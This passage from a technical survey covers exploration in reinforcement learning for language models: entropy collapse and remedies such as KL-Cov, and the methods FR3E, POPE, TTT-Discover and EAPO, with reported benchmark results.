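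Their two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, target the few tokens that drive the collapse. At the start of one run, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the policy at the tokens with the highest covariance. With KL-Cov, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion.

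Another remedy is to change the limits that GRPO, like PPO, places on how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability. According to *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. Raising the upper limit lets rare but successful tokens gain more probability in each update. In the experiments of Cui and colleagues, this helped early on, but training later became unstable, and the larger model's average accuracy reached only 47.2%.

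### Doubts about entropy as a measure

The formula linking entropy and accuracy does not prove that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that has learned everything it can from its training problems would also be confident and no longer improving. The KL-Cov experiments are better evidence, because they changed the training and accuracy rose. But Cui and colleagues found no relation between the level at which they held entropy and the model's performance. They also note that other groups saw different patterns with different models or data from other sources.

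*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) goes further and rewards a model for low entropy, without checking whether its answers are correct. The reported improvement in reasoning implies that lower entropy is not always harmful. Confidence may help as long as it matches accuracy, which would reconcile the findings. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that confidence matches accuracy less well when entropy collapses more severely.

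Average entropy also doesn't show where a model is uncertain. The model may be unsure which method to try, or only which of two synonyms to use, which makes no difference to the solution. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) finds higher entropy at words that direct the reasoning, such as "because" and "however", and when a model checks its own work. It proposes adding a limited entropy term to each token's advantage. Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) object in *Learning to Explore* that, for agents that act in an environment, a high-entropy action may still reveal nothing useful.

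*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) uses another measure, the smallest number of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16% and 4%, that number is three. This is easier to interpret than entropy, but it still measures variety in wording. A more direct measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts solves the problem.

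### Branching at uncertain tokens

In text, an agent can return exactly to an earlier state, because a program can copy the first half of an answer and have the model continue from there. The model doesn't have to generate that first half again, so random actions can't disturb the return.

Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, use this in a method called FR3E, which they modelled on Go-Explore. They name two obstacles in training language models, the loss of promising paths and the failure to return to them, which correspond closely to detachment and derailment. FR3E works as follows:

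1. The model writes a complete answer.
2. The program finds the tokens at which the model was least certain.
3. It cuts the answer at those points and has the model write several continuations from each.
4. The share of correct continuations gives an estimate of how promising each point is.
5. The model trains on these continuations, with smaller updates where the estimate has risen since the previous point and larger ones where it has fallen.

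If the share of correct continuations rises from 25% to 75% between two points, the program multiplies the update by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. This reduction is meant to keep the model from committing too quickly to a path that already works.

On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, FR3E raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model to 40.2%, compared with 34.1% for an improved version of GRPO. For a model specialised in mathematics, accuracy was 39.1% with both methods, although FR3E kept the model's entropy higher. The two methods used different amounts of computation, so the comparison is approximate.

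FR3E removes derailment on the way to a branching point, but it does less to prevent detachment because it branches from answers the model has just written and keeps no lasting archive. It also discards any problem on which all the first attempts fail, so it can't help with problems the model never solves.

### Training from partial solutions

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) studies those problems. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO gives them all the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers collected problems that a model with 4 billion parameters had failed in all 128 attempts. An entropy bonus and a looser upper limit on updates each raised entropy sharply, so the model wrote more varied text, but neither made many more of the problems solvable.

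Adding easier problems made matters worse. The researchers attribute this to ray interference, in which progress on one part of a task holds back another. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, the model learned the hard one much more slowly when the easy one was unrelated than when it was closely related. The two easy problems were equally difficult, so difficulty alone can't explain the gap.

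POPE gives the model the opening of a solution written by a person or another reliable source. It tries openings of different lengths and keeps the shortest one from which the model succeeds at least once. The model then trains on equal numbers of hard problems with and without these openings. The table gives the model's success on the hard training problems after training, without the openings.

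| Training problems | One attempt, ordinary training | One attempt, POPE | 16 attempts, ordinary training | 16 attempts, POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

The gains on new problems were smaller. With 1,000 easy problems in the mix, the single-attempt success rate rose from 37.0% to 40.5% on HMMT 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, and hardly changed on AIME 2025.

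POPE resembles the backward algorithm, but it keeps the same opening throughout instead of gradually moving the starting point back. The model therefore has to learn to reach that point by itself. Qu and colleagues think it manages this because it often goes back over the opening while reasoning, and so also practises from earlier points. When they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening, it solved more problems when given the opening but did worse without it.

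The partial solution removes derailment during the assisted attempts. It also replaces much of the exploration, since someone else has already found the promising state. POPE therefore can't help with a problem that nobody has solved.

### An archive of solutions

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) present TTT-Discover in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. The method trains a language model on a single unsolved scientific or engineering problem to find one solution better than any known. The reward is a continuous score, such as the speed of a program, so even a poor solution provides some guidance.

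The researchers argue that ordinary reinforcement learning suits this aim badly because it maximises average reward, so the model can settle on safe solutions instead of risky ones that might set a record. TTT-Discover weights each solution in proportion to exp(βR), where R is its reward and β controls how strongly the weighting favours higher rewards. With β = 20, a solution with a reward of 1.0 gets over seven times the weight of one with 0.9.

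The program also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and gives the model one of them to improve. It picks the solution s with the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s)).

Q(s) is the best reward so far among solutions developed directly from s, or the reward of s if the program has not yet started from s. P(s) is higher for solutions that rank higher in the archive. T is the number of times the program has selected a starting solution, n(s) is the number of times it has selected s or one of its descendants, and c sets the weight of exploration.

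Suppose c is 1 and T is 99. Solution A has Q = 0.9, P = 0.03 and n = 49, which gives 0.906. Solution B has Q = 0.8 and P = 0.02 and has never served as a starting point, so its value is 1.0 and the program picks it. Because n(s) includes descendants, repeatedly refining one family of solutions also makes its ancestors less attractive. Because the program uses the best result instead of the average, one excellent descendant can outweigh many failures.

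In one competition for fast graphics-processor code, TTT-Discover produced a program that ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100 chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It also improved the best known bound for a mathematical problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380924 to 0.380876. A run typically cost about $500. TTT-Discover combines the archive, the new objective and continued training, so these results alone don't show how much the archive contributed.

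As in FR3E, derailment can't occur on the way back, and the archive protects against detachment as Go-Explore's does. The remaining risk is choosing the wrong starting points, which the exploration term reduces.

### Returning in live software

When an agent uses a phone app or a website, copying the text doesn't restore the account, the shopping basket or the messages on a server, even if the text records everything the agent saw. Developers can save and reload a virtual machine, but that doesn't undo an email the agent has sent or an order it has placed elsewhere. Replaying the same clicks, as GLoW replays its commands, can fail if the page has changed.

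An agent in live software therefore has to take further actions to return to an earlier state, and every exploratory action may make that harder. Hua and colleagues tested agents that try alternatives whenever they meet an unfamiliar screen. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, this lowered the score in 8 of 12 combinations of training method and model size, in one case from 61.2 to 56.3. The researchers attribute this to poor choices of what to try and poor use of what the agents learned, but they did not measure how often the agents failed to get back, so derailment may also have contributed.

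Their method, EAPO, trains the agent to explore only when the information is likely to be worth it. The agent keeps a written memory of what it has seen. Its exploration reward is the larger of two estimates: how useful the current memory is for completing the task, and γ² times how useful it would be with the new observation added. With γ = 0.95, γ² is about 0.9, so exploring raises the reward only if it makes the memory at least 11% more useful. The researchers report improvements of 20% to 60% over existing methods across four environments. EAPO preserves what the agent has learned, but it can't restore the software to an earlier state.

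Carlson tested an exploring agent in simulated homes that walks to each target instead of loading a saved state. A navigation model trained on the agent's journeys succeeded 58% more often in unfamiliar scenes than one trained on shortest-path demonstrations. This shows that exploration without saved states can produce useful training data. But an agent that takes a wrong turn in a home can usually walk back, while one that deletes a file may be unable to recover it.
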